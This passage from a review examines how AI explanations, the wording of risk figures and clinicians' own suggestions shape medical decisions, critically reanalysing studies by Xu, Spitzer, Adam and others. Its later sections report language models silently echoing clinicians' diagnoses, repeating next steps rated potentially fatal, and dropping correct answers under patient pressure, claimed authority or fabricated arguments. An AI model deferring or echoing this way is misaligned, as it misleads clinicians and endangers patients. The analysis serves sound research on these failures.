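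Xu and colleagues' second measure, deference, does not solve the problem. They call participants deferential if all their correct answers were on images the AI also got right. But most physicians who ignored the AI and were right 11.5% of the time would still count as deferential, because they would get two wrong-advice images both wrong 78% of the time, and three all wrong 69% of the time. The measure works better for the lay people, who were right 69.7% of the time unaided. Only about 9% of them would get both wrong-advice images wrong by chance, assuming those images were no harder than the rest.

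The same flaw affects two other findings. Deferential participants were less accurate before they saw any advice, which Xu and colleagues take to mean that the people who most need help are the easiest to mislead. That may be true, but the definition of deference partly guarantees the lower accuracy, since less accurate people are more likely to miss the images that the AI also misses. Xu and colleagues also gave the physicians' task to 320 medical students and found that the share of deferential participants was about 7 percentage points higher than among physicians (p = 0.037). Knowing less dermatology would alone produce a difference in that direction.

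There is some evidence that reasons also helped physicians judge when they were likely to be right. The correlation between their confidence and accuracy was 0.49 with language-model reasons, compared with 0.08 without AI. This benefit held even when the AI was wrong, whereas among lay people, reasons weakened the link between confidence and accuracy in those cases. The benefit could matter in practice even if accuracy does not improve, because physicians who know which diagnoses are uncertain can refer those patients to a dermatologist.

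### What happens when the AI answers first

All the physician results by format so far come from participants who gave their own diagnosis before seeing the AI's. Xu and colleagues showed other participants the AI's answer from the start, then had them review each image again with the answer hidden.

In an article from Columbia DBMI, Xu says that language-model explanations shown first "produced particularly strong deference" even among physicians. The claim appears to refer to a rise of 19 percentage points in the share of deferential physicians, the largest for any format. The study split its 153 physicians among eight combinations of format and order, with about 19 in each group on average, so a rise of that size is three or four people. The rise also depends on a measure that counts most physicians as deferential to begin with.

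Final accuracy barely depended on whether participants saw the AI's output before or after giving their own answer. Physicians who saw it first ended 2.0 points lower than those who answered first (confidence interval from 9.1 points lower to 5.0 points higher, p = 0.572). For lay people, the difference was half a point.

Xu and colleagues described this result more cautiously in the published paper than in the preprint. In the abstract of the 2025 preprint, they wrote that seeing the AI first led to worse outcomes for both groups when the AI was wrong. In the abstract of the August 2026 *Nature Medicine* version, which appears on Stanford University's *All Publications* page, they wrote only that seeing the AI first "may lead to stronger anchoring bias".

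Xu's statement about strong deference does not contradict the description of physicians as resilient, because "resilient" refers to the accuracy of physicians who answered first and "strong deference" refers to a count of physicians who saw the AI first. Neither finding is well established. The experiment gives a reason to suspect that early explanations anchor physicians, and Xu and colleagues recommend that clinicians commit to a diagnosis before they see the AI's, but that recommendation needs stronger evidence than these numbers.

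### Whether step-by-step reasons expose errors

Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) make the strongest claim in favour of explanations. In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, they conclude that physicians are better able to identify and correct a model's errors when it explains its reasoning.

In one experiment, 101 radiologists in the United States, with an average of 13.6 years of medical experience, each diagnosed the same 20 cases from a teaching series in the *New England Journal of Medicine*. Each case had a few lines about the patient and one or two CT or MRI images, and the radiologists typed in a diagnosis. Twenty-four of them worked without AI. The rest saw output from GPT-4 in one of three formats: a plain answer, a ranked list of five diagnoses with a short justification for each, or a step-by-step account of the reasoning.

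| GPT-4's output | Radiologists | GPT-4's own accuracy | Radiologists' gain over no AI | Followed GPT-4 when diagnosis and explanation were both wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain answer | 24 | 75% | 5.0 points | 30.6% |
| Ranked list | 30 | 65% for the first diagnosis | 2.5 points | 80.0% |
| Step-by-step reasons | 23 | 80% | 12.2 points | 30.4% |

Only the gain from step-by-step reasons was statistically significant (95% confidence interval 5.3 to 19.2). Radiologists who saw these reasons also scored 7.2 points higher than those who saw the plain answer (0.3 to 14.2).

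The last column does not support the claim about catching errors. Radiologists followed wrong advice just as often with step-by-step reasons as with the plain answer. Some plain answers also paired a wrong diagnosis with a correct explanation, and radiologists followed those 25.0% of the time. The percentages and group sizes imply that radiologists followed wrong plain answers about 28% of the time overall, slightly less often than wrong step-by-step answers. Step-by-step reasons appear to help radiologists reject wrong advice only when compared with the ranked list.

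Step-by-step reasons did affect how often radiologists accepted correct diagnoses. When GPT-4's diagnosis was right but its explanation was wrong, radiologists followed the diagnosis 94.0% of the time with step-by-step reasons and 81.2% with the plain answer. When both were right, the figures were almost equal, at 90.8% and 90.1%. Radiologists who saw the steps therefore followed correct diagnoses at least as often when the steps were faulty as when they were sound. This suggests that they weren't checking the steps closely, although the two percentages come from different cases.

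GPT-4's advice was also better in the step-by-step group, because asking the model to reason in steps changed some of its answers. It got 16 of the 20 cases right, compared with 15 in the plain group. That one extra right answer could account for about 1 to 4.5 points of the 7.2-point difference in the radiologists' average accuracy, depending on how often they would have found the diagnosis despite wrong advice.

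Spitzer and colleagues tried to correct for this with a regression that controlled for whether GPT-4's diagnosis and explanation were right. Step-by-step reasons still did better than the plain answer (p = 0.016), which is the best evidence for their position. But the groups received wrong advice on different sets of cases, four in the step-by-step group and five in the plain group. With so few cases, a regression can do little to separate the effect of the format from the peculiarities of the cases.

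Spitzer and colleagues also separately analyzed the cases where the advice was equally right or wrong in every group. The percentages they report are consistent with there being eight such cases. Radiologists scored 94.0% on these with step-by-step reasons, 95.8% with the ranked list, 89.6% with the plain answer and 77.6% without AI, and step-by-step reasons had no significant effect. Spitzer and colleagues point out that this comparison leaves out cases where AI support made a larger difference. It also provides almost no evidence about whether radiologists catch the AI's errors, since scores this high suggest that GPT-4 was right in all or nearly all of the eight cases.

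The ranked list result is more worrying, because doctors draw up lists of possible diagnoses to avoid settling on one too early. The list's first diagnosis was wrong in seven cases, and in three of those the right diagnosis was second. Radiologists still followed the wrong first diagnosis 80.0% of the time when its explanation was wrong and 63.3% of the time when its explanation was correct.

Spitzer and colleagues suggest that a list of five feels complete, which discourages people from thinking of anything else. They cite 1970s research on how people judge the completeness of fault trees, branching diagrams of the ways a system can fail. This could explain why a physician might overlook a diagnosis missing from the list, like the torn aorta in the chest-pain case. It does not explain why radiologists passed over a correct diagnosis in second place, though the ranking may have anchored them.

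Some of the 80.0% may not be due to the list. The radiologists who saw AI output did not record their own diagnosis first, so anyone who reached the same wrong diagnosis independently counted as having followed GPT-4. If the list format led GPT-4 into mistakes that radiologists also tend to make, the figure would overstate GPT-4's influence.

GPT-4 on its own was more accurate than any of the four groups of radiologists. Even in the best group, the radiologists lost more accuracy by rejecting good advice than they gained by correcting bad advice. An explanation that makes specialists more willing to accept a correct diagnosis is therefore useful, but this differs from the benefit Spitzer and colleagues claim.

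### Why the results differ

| Experiment | Participants | Task | Explanation | Did participants answer first? | Share of wrong advice | Effect of the explanation when advice was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jabbour and colleagues | Hospital clinicians | Rate three possible causes | Heat map | No | Half the AI-assisted cases used a biased model | No significant change |
| *Fool Me Once?* | Doctors and students, not specialists | Judge whether one finding is present | Written reasons | No | 30% | More agreement than with bare advice when the reasons were mostly accurate |
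| Xu and colleagues, lay people | No medical training | Choose between two diagnoses | Language-model reasons | Yes | 17% | 6.5 points worse than the bare prediction |
| Xu and colleagues, physicians | Primary care physicians | Name the disease | Language-model reasons | Yes | About 21% | No clear change |
| Spitzer and colleagues | Radiologists | Name the disease | Step-by-step reasons | No | 20% | Same as the plain answer |

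The task probably explains much of the difference between lay people and physicians in Xu's experiments. Lay people chose between two options, so anyone who rejected a wrong answer was right, but physicians had to name the disease and could reject a wrong answer without finding the right one. If reasons persuaded an extra 10% of each group to accept a wrong answer, the lay people's accuracy on the images with wrong answers would fall by 10 points. The physicians' would fall by about one point, because only 11.5% of them would have been right otherwise. Two groups that were equally easy to persuade could therefore produce these results. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that the two experiments are not directly comparable.

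This cannot account for Spitzer's result, because Spitzer and colleagues counted how often radiologists followed wrong advice as well as how often they were right. A likelier reason is that the plain answers sometimes gave a brief rationale too. They averaged 63 words, while the step-by-step answers averaged 189. If a couple of sentences are enough to make a wrong answer persuasive, both groups would have shown most of the effect. In the other experiments, the comparison group saw only a label, sometimes with a confidence figure.

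Expertise may also matter, since specialists are plausibly better at spotting a bad argument in their own field. The participants misled by written reasons were lay people, students and doctors reading outside their specialty, while Spitzer's radiologists were working in their own. But the experiments also differed in task, format and comparison group, so none of them isolates the effect of expertise. Specialists can still be misled, as the radiologists often followed the top entry in a wrong list.

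Whether participants answered before seeing the AI's advice does not explain the conflicting results. Khanna's students and Xu's lay people both committed to an answer first, and reasons still increased the damage from wrong advice. Spitzer's radiologists did not answer first, and step-by-step reasons did them no measurable harm. Committing to an answer may reduce anchoring, but people can evidently still be persuaded by a good argument.

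The share of wrong advice doesn't account for the differing results either. Reasons did harm when 17% or 30% of the advice was wrong, but step-by-step reasons did none at 20%. Telling people about their errors also doesn't seem to be enough to prevent this harm. In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations*, participants learned after every answer whether they had been right, but written reasons still made them rely more on wrong predictions.

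The number of different wrong answers is a better guide to how much weight to give each result, because a single unusually convincing or unconvincing explanation can distort a result based on only a few. Spitzer's step-by-step group saw four wrong answers, while *Fool Me Once?* included 24, spread over six kinds of finding. Its evidence that written reasons can mislead clinicians is therefore less likely to depend on one or two odd cases than Spitzer's evidence that they do not.

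## How the wording of an answer changes a clinical decision

Adding an explanation to AI advice can change what a clinician does with it, and so can rewording the advice without changing any facts. Psychologists studied how wording affects doctors decades before AI tools began to summarise medical evidence.

### What counts as a framing effect

Two descriptions carry the same information if a careful reader of either one can work out the other using only arithmetic and the meaning of the words. If people make different decisions after reading two such descriptions, the difference is a framing effect.

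The standard demonstration of framing is a problem by the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman about a disease that threatens to kill 600 people. *Five Different Types of Framing Effects in Medical Situation* gives their results. When one programme would save 200 people for certain and another offered a one-in-three chance of saving everyone, 71% chose the certain option. When the same certain option was worded as "400 people will die", 72% chose the gamble.

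Other pairs of descriptions are harder to classify:

| Two descriptions | Can a reader derive each from the other? | Is a difference in decisions a framing effect? |
|---|---|---|
| "90% survive the operation" and "10% die" | Yes | Yes |
| "Cuts the risk by 25%" and "cuts the risk by half a percentage point" | Not without the starting risk | Only if both versions also give the starting risk |
| "An accident" and "a traffic accident, a drowning or any other accident" | Yes | Yes, though the longer version may remind a reader of something forgotten |
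| "Call the police" and "this man may become violent" | No, because the first also judges what the risk justifies | Not in the strict sense |
| A patient's case, and the same case with the patient's fear of treatment added | No | No |

The last pair resembles an experiment in *The Influence of Patient Persona and Affective Framing on Management Recommendations*, which tested ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude on 67 brain aneurysm cases. All three models gave a firm recommendation in every case written in the third person. When the patient spoke in the first person and expressed anxiety about treatment, Claude gave no firm recommendation in 13 cases. A doctor would want to know about the anxiety, so changing the advice in response may be appropriate.

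Emphasis can carry information too. A radiologist who puts a growing lung nodule in the first line of a report tells the reader that this finding matters most. A surgeon who says that 90% of patients survive, rather than that 10% die, may be hinting that the operation is a good idea. *On the Supposed Evidence for Libertarian Paternalism* rejects the view that rational people must always treat logically equivalent statements alike. But such a hint is worth less from an AI tool, which may only be repeating the wording of a paper it retrieved.

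### Survival and mortality

In *On the elicitation of preferences for alternative therapies* (1982), McNeil and colleagues asked 238 patients with various chronic conditions, 491 graduate students and 424 physicians to imagine they had lung cancer and choose between surgery and radiation therapy. Surgery was more dangerous at first but better in the long run. Of 100 people who had it, 10 would die during treatment and 66 within five years. With radiation, none would die during treatment but 78 would within five years.

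Some participants saw the figures expressed as deaths and others saw them expressed as survival. Overall, 75% chose surgery after the survival wording and 58% after the mortality wording. The physicians shifted in the same direction as the patients and students, although they were imagining themselves as patients rather than treating anyone.

McNeil and colleagues also found that surgery became more attractive when they named the two treatments, and when they gave life expectancies instead of cumulative probabilities. Neither is strictly a framing effect, because readers can infer things from the word "surgery" that they can't infer from an unnamed treatment, and they can't calculate a life expectancy from a few points on a survival curve.

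A developer can't use a general rule about gains and losses to predict which way a sentence will influence a prescriber. In the disease problem, describing outcomes as lives saved made people prefer the safe option. *Numbers do not add up* points out that the pattern reverses in choices between treatments, where survival wording favours the riskier treatment.

Later experiments support the main result. A systematic review of 40 experiments, *Describing treatment effects to patients. How they are expressed makes a difference*, estimates that people are 1.51 times as likely to prefer surgery when they read about survival rather than mortality (95% confidence interval 1.39 to 1.64). If 40% chose surgery after mortality wording, about 60% would choose it after survival wording. But in the dissertation *Human decision-making in medicine*, physicians showed the effect when the patients had haemophilia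 and not when they were intravenous drug users.

Giving both survival and mortality figures may not produce a neutral result. *Differences in Simulated Doctor and Patient Medical Decision Making* found that people who saw survival figures, with or without mortality figures, were more inclined to choose surgery than those who saw mortality figures alone. *Treatment Preferences of Patients and Physicians* (Mazur and Hickam, 1990) controlled for framing and found that the amount of data still affected preferences. When given figures for six points in time, both patients and physicians preferred the option that survival wording had favoured in earlier studies.

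The evidence from real care is less clear. Siminoff and Fetting's *Effects of outcome framing on treatment decisions* studied 100 patients and their physicians as they decided on further treatment for breast cancer. It found no significant association between how outcomes were framed and which treatment was chosen, but the physicians tended to frame outcomes in similar ways, which left little variation to compare.

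Intensive-care physicians in *Comparison of the accuracy of residents, senior physicians and surrogate decision-makers* predicted patients' survival better than chance, whether they were asked about surviving or dying. But the study's measure of accuracy depends only on how well physicians ranked their patients, so the score would be the same even if one wording had raised every estimate by ten points.

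### Relative and absolute risk

Suppose a drug lowers a patient's risk of a heart attack over five years from 2.0% to 1.5%. There are three common ways to report this:

- **Relative risk reduction:** (2.0 − 1.5) / 2.0 = 25%
- **Absolute risk reduction:** 2.0% − 1.5% = 0.5 percentage points
- **Number needed to treat:** 1 / 0.005 = 200 patients treated to prevent one heart attack

An AI tool could turn these into three explanations, all of them accurate:

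1. "The drug prevents a quarter of heart attacks in patients like this one."
2. "The drug lowers this patient's risk by half a percentage point. Without it, the chance of avoiding a heart attack is already 98%."
3. "If 200 patients like this one take the drug for five years, one of them will avoid a heart attack."

The first wording would probably encourage a physician to prescribe the drug, and the second would make it seem hardly worth prescribing. The third draws attention to the 199 people who take the drug without avoiding a heart attack, so it might lead the physician to ask about side effects and discuss the choice with the patient.

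The second and third explanations give the same absolute reduction, because a fall of half a percentage point always means one event prevented per 200 patients. The first leaves out the starting risk, so its 25% reduction could also describe a fall from 20% to 15%, which prevents one event per 20 patients. Root and Smeeth (2017), in *NNTs and NNHs*, make the same point about statins, which lower the risk of events such as heart attacks and strokes by about 20%. Over ten years, doctors would have to treat 500 people with a starting risk of 1% to prevent one event, but only 25 people with a starting risk of 20%.

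A tool that gives only the relative reduction therefore leaves out a fact the prescriber needs. If it also states that the risk falls from 2.0% to 1.5%, any remaining difference between the three explanations is a framing effect.

Mixing relative and absolute risks can distort the comparison between benefit and harm. Suppose a drug lowers the risk of heart attack from 2.0% to 1.5% and raises the risk of serious bleeding from 1.0% to 1.4%. Among 1,000 patients, it would prevent five heart attacks and cause four serious bleeds. Describing this as "a 25% reduction in heart attacks, with a 0.4-point increase in bleeding" makes the decision sound easy.

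How a treatment's effect is expressed influences clinicians. *Development and Piloting of a Web-Based Tool* cites research in which both laypeople and health professionals judged treatment effects to be larger and more convincing when they were presented as relative reductions. According to *Historical Review of the Use of Relative Risk Statistics*, Bucher and colleagues found that relative figures made physicians more inclined to prescribe cholesterol-lowering drugs. The review is critical of the usual case for those drugs, but this finding agrees with the other research.

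AI tools may repeat this problem when the papers they search have it. The same review describes a study by Schwartz and colleagues, which covered five years of papers in four leading medical journals. In their abstracts, 68% of the papers gave only relative risks, and only about half gave absolute risks anywhere. A retrieval-augmented tool that finds just the abstract may have no absolute figure to report. CONSORT, the reporting standard for clinical trials, recommends giving both relative and absolute risks, according to *Foundational Statistical Principles in Medical Research*.

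### Possibilities named separately

A description can also change a decision by naming specific possibilities instead of leaving them under a general heading. *Probability Judgment in Medicine* (Redelmeier, Koehler and colleagues, 1995) tested this in four small experiments.

In the first, 59 hospital doctors at Stanford read about a 22-year-old woman with pain in her lower right abdomen. Half gave probabilities for gastroenteritis, ectopic pregnancy and "none of the above". The other half had the same options plus appendicitis, a kidney infection and pelvic inflammatory disease. All of them knew the probabilities had to add up to 100%.

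Both groups should have given the same total probability to all diagnoses other than the original two. They gave those other diagnoses 50% when the list covered them only as "none of the above" and 69% when it named three of them. The average probability for gastroenteritis was 31% with the short list and 16% with the long one.

A second experiment shows that forgetting can't be the whole explanation, although the long list may have reminded some doctors of diseases they had forgotten. Redelmeier and colleagues described a man with a heart attack to 52 expert physicians in Tel Aviv and asked each to estimate the probability of one outcome. The average estimates were 14% for dying in hospital, 26% for leaving hospital but dying within a year, 55% for living between one and ten years, and 69% for living more than ten years. These outcomes cover every possibility and can't overlap, yet the estimates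 add up to 164%, and no physician could have forgotten that a patient might live longer or die sooner.

When 149 medical students judged either the same man's chance of surviving his hospital stay or his chance of dying during it, the two averages added up to 99%, so people were not simply overestimating whatever the question mentioned. The problem arose when the question named one possibility and left several others unnamed.

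In the fourth experiment, medical students read about a woman with lupus, an autoimmune disease, who had a fever and a headache. When the text mentioned only sinusitis as a possible diagnosis, 20% recommended a CT scan of her head. When it also mentioned four more serious possibilities, 32% did. The experiment did not establish which group made the better choice.

Language-model tools often produce lists like these. Judging by these experiments, leaving the torn aorta off the short list in the chest-pain case would make that diagnosis seem less likely. But naming every rare and dangerous possibility could make each seem likelier than it is and lead to unnecessary tests.

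In *Multiple Suggested Care Alternatives and Decision-Making of Primary Care Physicians*, Altinger, Maher and colleagues (2025) studied how the number of alternatives listed affected the decisions of 402 physicians. Each physician decided whether to keep to an existing plan, such as prescribing an opioid for back pain, or choose an alternative that included an anti-inflammatory drug. They chose an alternative in 44.0% of decisions when the text offered one such drug and in 62.1% when it offered two or more. An often-cited earlier experiment by Redelmeier and Shafir found the opposite, with 47% choosing an alternative when there was one and 28% when there were two.

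This conflict is a reason for caution about small experiments from the 1990s, but it doesn't undermine the four described above. Naming more drugs drew more physicians to that kind of treatment, which if anything agrees with those four. However, an extra drug is also an extra option, so the difference isn't purely due to framing. Altinger and colleagues cite a closer test of framing by Tannenbaum and colleagues, which changed only how the options were grouped. Physicians were 11 percentage points less likely to choose aggressive treatments when these shared a single line and the preferred treatments each had their own.

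### Instruction and description

*Mitigating the impact of biased artificial intelligence in emergency decision-making* (Adam, Balagopalan and colleagues, 2022) reports the best-known experiment on the wording of AI advice. In 2021, the researchers recruited 438 clinicians and 516 people without clinical expertise. Each participant read eight summaries of calls to a fictitious crisis line, each about a man in a mental-health emergency. For each one, they chose whether to send medical help or call the police. They were told to call the police only if they thought the man might become violent. The researchers randomly varied the man's race and whether the summary identified him as Muslim.

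The advice came from GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model. The researchers deliberately trained one version to suggest calling the police more often for African-American or Muslim men. Some participants saw the instruction "our model thinks you should call for police help". Others saw the description "our model has flagged this call for risk of violence", or no flag when the instruction would have been to send medical help.

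The table gives odds ratios for the clinicians. A ratio above 1 means they were more likely to call the police, and an asterisk marks a statistically significant result.

| Advice | African-American man compared with white man | Muslim man compared with man of unstated religion | AI suggested police compared with medical help |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.84 | 0.85 | – |
| Biased, as an instruction | 1.54* | 1.49* | 2.82* |
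| Biased, as a description | 1.12 | 0.79 | 0.87 |
| Unbiased, as an instruction | 0.72 | 0.98 | 2.74* |
| Unbiased, as a description | 0.99 | 1.01 | 1.57* |

Clinicians showed no significant bias on their own but became biased when given biased instructions. Adam and colleagues conclude that descriptions let clinicians keep their original, unbiased judgement. The strongest evidence for this is that clinicians clearly followed the biased model less when it gave descriptions (0.87) than when it gave instructions (2.82). But the confidence intervals for the effect of race overlap so much that the difference between 1.54 and 1.12 could easily be due to chance. The difference for religion is less likely to be due to chance.

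An instruction presents a finished decision, which the clinician can only accept or reject. A flag provides one consideration and leaves the clinician to decide whether the risk justifies calling the police. Adam and colleagues suggest that this gives people room to correct the model's mistakes. Alternatively, flags may be easier to ignore. Clinicians appeared to follow the unbiased model less when it gave flags rather than instructions (1.57 against 2.74). The experiment had no correct answers, so it could not measure the quality of their decisions.

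The two versions also differ in content. An instruction to call the police includes a judgement about how much risk is acceptable, which a flag leaves to the clinician. *Owning Decisions* adds that descriptions aren't neutral either, because biases towards certain goals and values can shape what a system reports.

The experiment can't establish how clinicians would respond to the tools they use now. Its participants saw one fixed sentence per case, with no reasons, citations or opportunity to ask questions. A current chatbot might combine an instruction, a description and several paragraphs of argument in one answer. The choice between an ambulance and the police is also very different from most prescribing decisions.

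A more recent trial suggests the opposite. In *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions*, Sivaraman, Levin and colleagues (2026) gave 228 critical care physicians difficult cases of sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection. The advice came from a model that compared each patient with similar past patients, not from a language model. Five experts had already rated every possible treatment.

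| What physicians saw | Decisions that matched a top-rated treatment |
|---|---|
| No AI advice | 47.1% |
| One recommended treatment | 56.3% |
| Two or three options to consider | 47.9% |
| One to three options to avoid | 42.9% |

In one trial, physicians made significantly better decisions when given a single recommendation than when given a list of options to avoid, even though the recommendations were poor. Physicians who always followed them would have chosen a top-rated treatment only 31.8% of the time. None of the three advice formats differed significantly from no advice, so the trial doesn't show that recommendations help.

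Physicians often adjusted poor recommendations instead of accepting them, for example by keeping the advice about fluids but changing the drugs that raise blood pressure. This may explain part of the conflict with Adam's results, because the sepsis physicians had 14 to 16 treatments to choose from and could move partway toward the advice, while the crisis-line participants had only two choices. The sepsis formats also differed in the facts they gave physicians, since a list of the worst options doesn't show which option the model ranks best.

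Mastrianni, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *To Recommend or Not to Recommend*, gave 35 trauma clinicians simulated emergencies under time pressure, sometimes with a summary of the patient's findings and sometimes with a recommendation as well. A quarter of the recommendations were wrong. The odds of a correct decision were 1.44 times as high with the recommendation as with the summary alone, but the difference could be due to chance (95% confidence interval 0.96 to 2.14). In about a third of the decisions meant to include a recommendation, participants moved on before it appeared, which made any effect harder to detect.

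### From human wording to AI explanations

Very few experiments appear to have changed only the wording of a language model's advice and measured what clinicians then did. The claim that AI explanations produce framing effects in clinicians is therefore mostly an inference from older research.

It is reasonable to infer that the wording of AI answers also affects clinicians' decisions, because physicians in the older experiments also read short texts and the effects did not depend on who had written them. The effects may be weaker with a chatbot, since a clinician can ask it for the absolute risk, a long answer may give the same figure in several forms, and clinicians may be more suspicious of a machine's choice of words than of a colleague's. But a tool that consistently uses one format could influence thousands of prescribers in the same direction, while the habits of individual colleagues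 might partly cancel out.

The wording of a question can also change the recommendation a model gives the clinician. *Same Probabilities, Different Advice* (Zhang, Cui and colleagues, 2026) tested seven language models on 240 scenarios, a quarter of them about healthcare. Each scenario stated either the chance of a good outcome or the matching chance of not getting it. The models could recommend yes, no or uncertain, and the recommendation changed in 32.4% of comparisons. Only 0.6% were direct reversals between yes and no. The most common change was from "uncertain" with the favourable wording to "no" with the unfavourable one.

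A model might therefore give different advice depending on whether the paper it retrieved reports survival or mortality. The wording of the clinician's question can also matter. *This Treatment Works, Right?* (2026) found that models' agreement with the evidence fell from about 76.1% to 71.5% when technical questions were framed.

In a smaller test with three models, Zhang and colleagues found that stating both probabilities reduced changes in the recommendation from 34.2% to 6.7%, about the rate at which recommendations changed when the models were given the same wording twice. Stating both may help human readers less, since people in the simulated treatment study who saw survival and mortality figures together still favored surgery more than those who saw mortality alone.

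## How a clinician's own suggestion returns as an AI explanation

A clinician's question often contains the clinician's own suspicion. Suppose the physician in the chest-pain case had typed, "I think this is a heart attack. Should I start anticoagulation?" The words "heart attack" would steer both the search and the model towards that diagnosis, and the model would then cite the troponin and the electrocardiogram as reasons for it. The physician could easily mistake this fluent argument for a second opinion.

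If the diagnosis is wrong, the physician and the AI now agree and are both wrong. *Reply to*, a published answer to Rosenbacke and colleagues, calls this a false confirmation error and lists it among the errors of AI-assisted diagnosis. A count of harmful reversals would miss it because the physician never had the right diagnosis to abandon.

### Why an echo should add no confidence

Suppose the physician thinks a heart attack is 60% likely. A tool that sees the findings but not the physician's opinion names a heart attack in 80% of patients who are having one, and in 30% of similar patients who are not. If this tool agrees with the physician:

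odds of a heart attack = (0.60 / 0.40) × (0.80 / 0.30) = 4, or 80%

Now suppose the tool always returns whatever the physician suggests. It names a heart attack in every patient, with or without one:

odds of a heart attack = (0.60 / 0.40) × (1.00 / 1.00) = 1.5, or 60%

The agreement was certain in advance, so the physician has learned nothing from it.

Real tools fall somewhere between the two. If a tool copies the physician's suggestion in half the cases where it would otherwise have named something else, it agrees in 90% of heart attacks and 65% of other cases. Its agreement should raise the physician's confidence only to 67.5%. Its disagreement should lower that confidence to 30%, the same as with the independent tool, because copying halves the rate of disagreement whether the physician is right or wrong. A clinician who has told a tool what they suspect should therefore give less weight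 to its agreement, but not to its disagreement.

The reasons can still be useful if they mention something the physician overlooked, but they add nothing if they only rearrange the findings the physician typed in.

### How much of a clinician's input models repeat

Lopez, Everett and colleagues (2026), in *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations*, measured how much of a clinician's thinking reappears in a model's answer. They ran eight models in 21 configurations on 61 difficult cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, 20 times per case. In some runs the prompt contained only the case, and in others it also included a clinician's list of possible diagnoses and next steps, with an instruction to analyse the case independently and not mimic the clinician.

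The instruction did not prevent copying. When the model was given the clinician's list, the share of answers containing at least three of the clinician's diagnoses rose from 65.8% to 93.5%. For next steps, it rose from 20.3% to 53.8%. Lopez and colleagues call this silent content echoing. They distinguish it from sycophancy because a clinician can see when a model openly agrees, while an echoed diagnosis appears as part of the model's own analysis.

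They also tested GPT-4o on lists that practising physicians had written during a trial that Everett, Bunning and colleagues describe in *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*. With those lists, the share of answers with at least three matching diagnoses rose from 8.3% to 79.4%.

When the clinician's list included the correct diagnosis, the models included it 20.4 percentage points more often than they did unaided. When the researchers removed that diagnosis from the list, the models included it 5.4 points less often than unaided. This drop varied widely by model. GPT-4o, the oldest OpenAI model tested, dropped 29.8 points, while Gemini 3 Pro hardly changed.

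The lists without the correct diagnosis also contained bad next steps, which clinicians had rated for potential harm. The worst rating was death. GPT-4o repeated 77.8% of the steps with that rating in at least one of its 20 runs, and 29.6% in more than half of its runs. Gemini 3 Pro, at its higher reasoning setting, repeated 11.1% at least once. These percentages imply that there were only 27 such steps, and they include any steps that a model would have suggested without seeing the list.

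Patients' beliefs can enter an AI explanation the same way. In *The Patient Is Always Right?* (2026), models playing the clinician faced three turns of pressure from a patient with a mistaken belief. They changed their leading diagnosis to the patient's in 23.2% of cases overall, and in 32.1% when the belief was close to the truth. GPT-5.6 Luna, a recent OpenAI model, adopted 15.7% of these close beliefs but changed its leading diagnosis in 41.5% of those conversations, so pressure can change a model's diagnosis even when the model does not adopt the patient's belief.

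The wording of a question has a smaller effect. *This Treatment Works, Right?* used 6,614 pairs of patient questions, such as "Does X work for Y?" and "Does X not work for Y?", and gave eight models the same trial abstracts for both. Two answers to the same positive question reached different conclusions about a quarter of the time, and opposite wording added only about four percentage points. The increase was 3.0 points for single questions and 7.7 points in conversations where the patient kept pressing one view. These figures measure agreement between answers, not accuracy. The effect could be larger in a tool that searches with the patient's own words, since the two questions might retrieve different papers.

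### Arguments and titles

A clinician can give an AI model a reason for a diagnosis as well as the diagnosis itself. *AI Can Be Easily Persuaded in Clinical Decision Making* tested GPT-4o on 308 exam-style questions with five options each. After answering, GPT-4o received a message saying that it was wrong and naming another option. When its original answer was right, it switched to the wrong option 1.2% of the time. Attributing the message to a clinician with professional authority raised this to 3.8%. Adding a fabricated argument from a clinician instead raised it to 31.2%, and using both raised it to 38.7%.

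GPT-4o had written the fabricated arguments itself, in a separate step where the researchers told it that a wrong option was correct and asked it to explain why. It then abandoned correct answers when shown these arguments, which fits the concern that a model can argue equally well for right and wrong answers.

The model's stated confidence also does not reliably show whether it has deferred to the clinician's suggestion. In one high-risk condition, the researchers told GPT-4o that the physician had been right in all nine previous cases. It then reported an average confidence of 91.5 out of 100 after wrong decisions and 92.0 after right ones.

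In *ROUNDS*, Fang, Chen and colleagues (2026) varied who gave the advice. Seven models diagnosed 1,035 cases and then received the same wrong diagnosis from either experienced clinicians or neighbours with no medical training. Every model was less accurate after the clinicians' advice, by 4.6 to 38.2 points. GPT-5-mini scored 72.9% with no advice, 72.8% after the neighbours' advice and 58.7% after the clinicians' advice. Med42-8B, a small model adapted for medicine, scored 46.2%, 42.3% and 7.7% respectively.

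The two messages differed in wording as well as source. The clinicians had "independently reviewed" the case and "concluded" what it was, while the neighbours only agreed on what they "think". When Fang and colleagues changed only the description of the source, GPT-5-mini scored 64.9% after the clinicians' advice and 71.8% after the neighbours'. This 6.9-point gap is about half the original, so the clinicians' title explains only part of it.

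### Telling proper updating from deference

A model should give some weight to a clinician's view, because the clinician may have examined the patient and noticed something missing from the written case. Even otherwise, a clinician is a better guide than a neighbour. If several experienced clinicians really had reached the same diagnosis independently, that would be strong evidence. All the advice in Fang's comparison was wrong, so even a model that weighed it sensibly could have lost accuracy.

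Lopez's figures also seem to favour sharing one's view. The models gained 20.4 points when the clinician's list contained the correct diagnosis and lost 5.4 when it didn't, so sharing the list would help on average as long as it contained the correct diagnosis more than about 21% of the time. But the losses come when the clinician has missed the diagnosis, which is when a second opinion matters most.

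Giving a model both right and wrong challenges can show whether it updates on evidence or defers to the clinician. A model that responds to evidence will switch its answer far more often when the clinician is right, while a deferential one will switch about equally often either way. If the clinician and the model disagree and one of them is right, a switch by the model should multiply the clinician's odds of being right by the switch rate for right challenges divided by the rate for wrong ones.

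| Cases | Model | Clinician's challenge | Switched when the clinician was right | Switched when the clinician was wrong | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exam questions | GPT-4o | Bare answer | 19.6% | 1.2% | 16 |
| Exam questions | GPT-4o | Answer with authority | 28.3% | 3.8% | 7.4 |
| Exam questions | GPT-4o | Answer with argument | 93.5% | 31.2% | 3.0 |
| Exam questions | GPT-4o | Answer with both | 97.8% | 38.7% | 2.5 |
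| Journal cases | GPT-4o | Answer with argument | 100.0% | 97.0% | 1.03 |
| Journal cases | GPT-5, no reasoning | Answer with argument | 86.4% | 45.7% | 1.9 |
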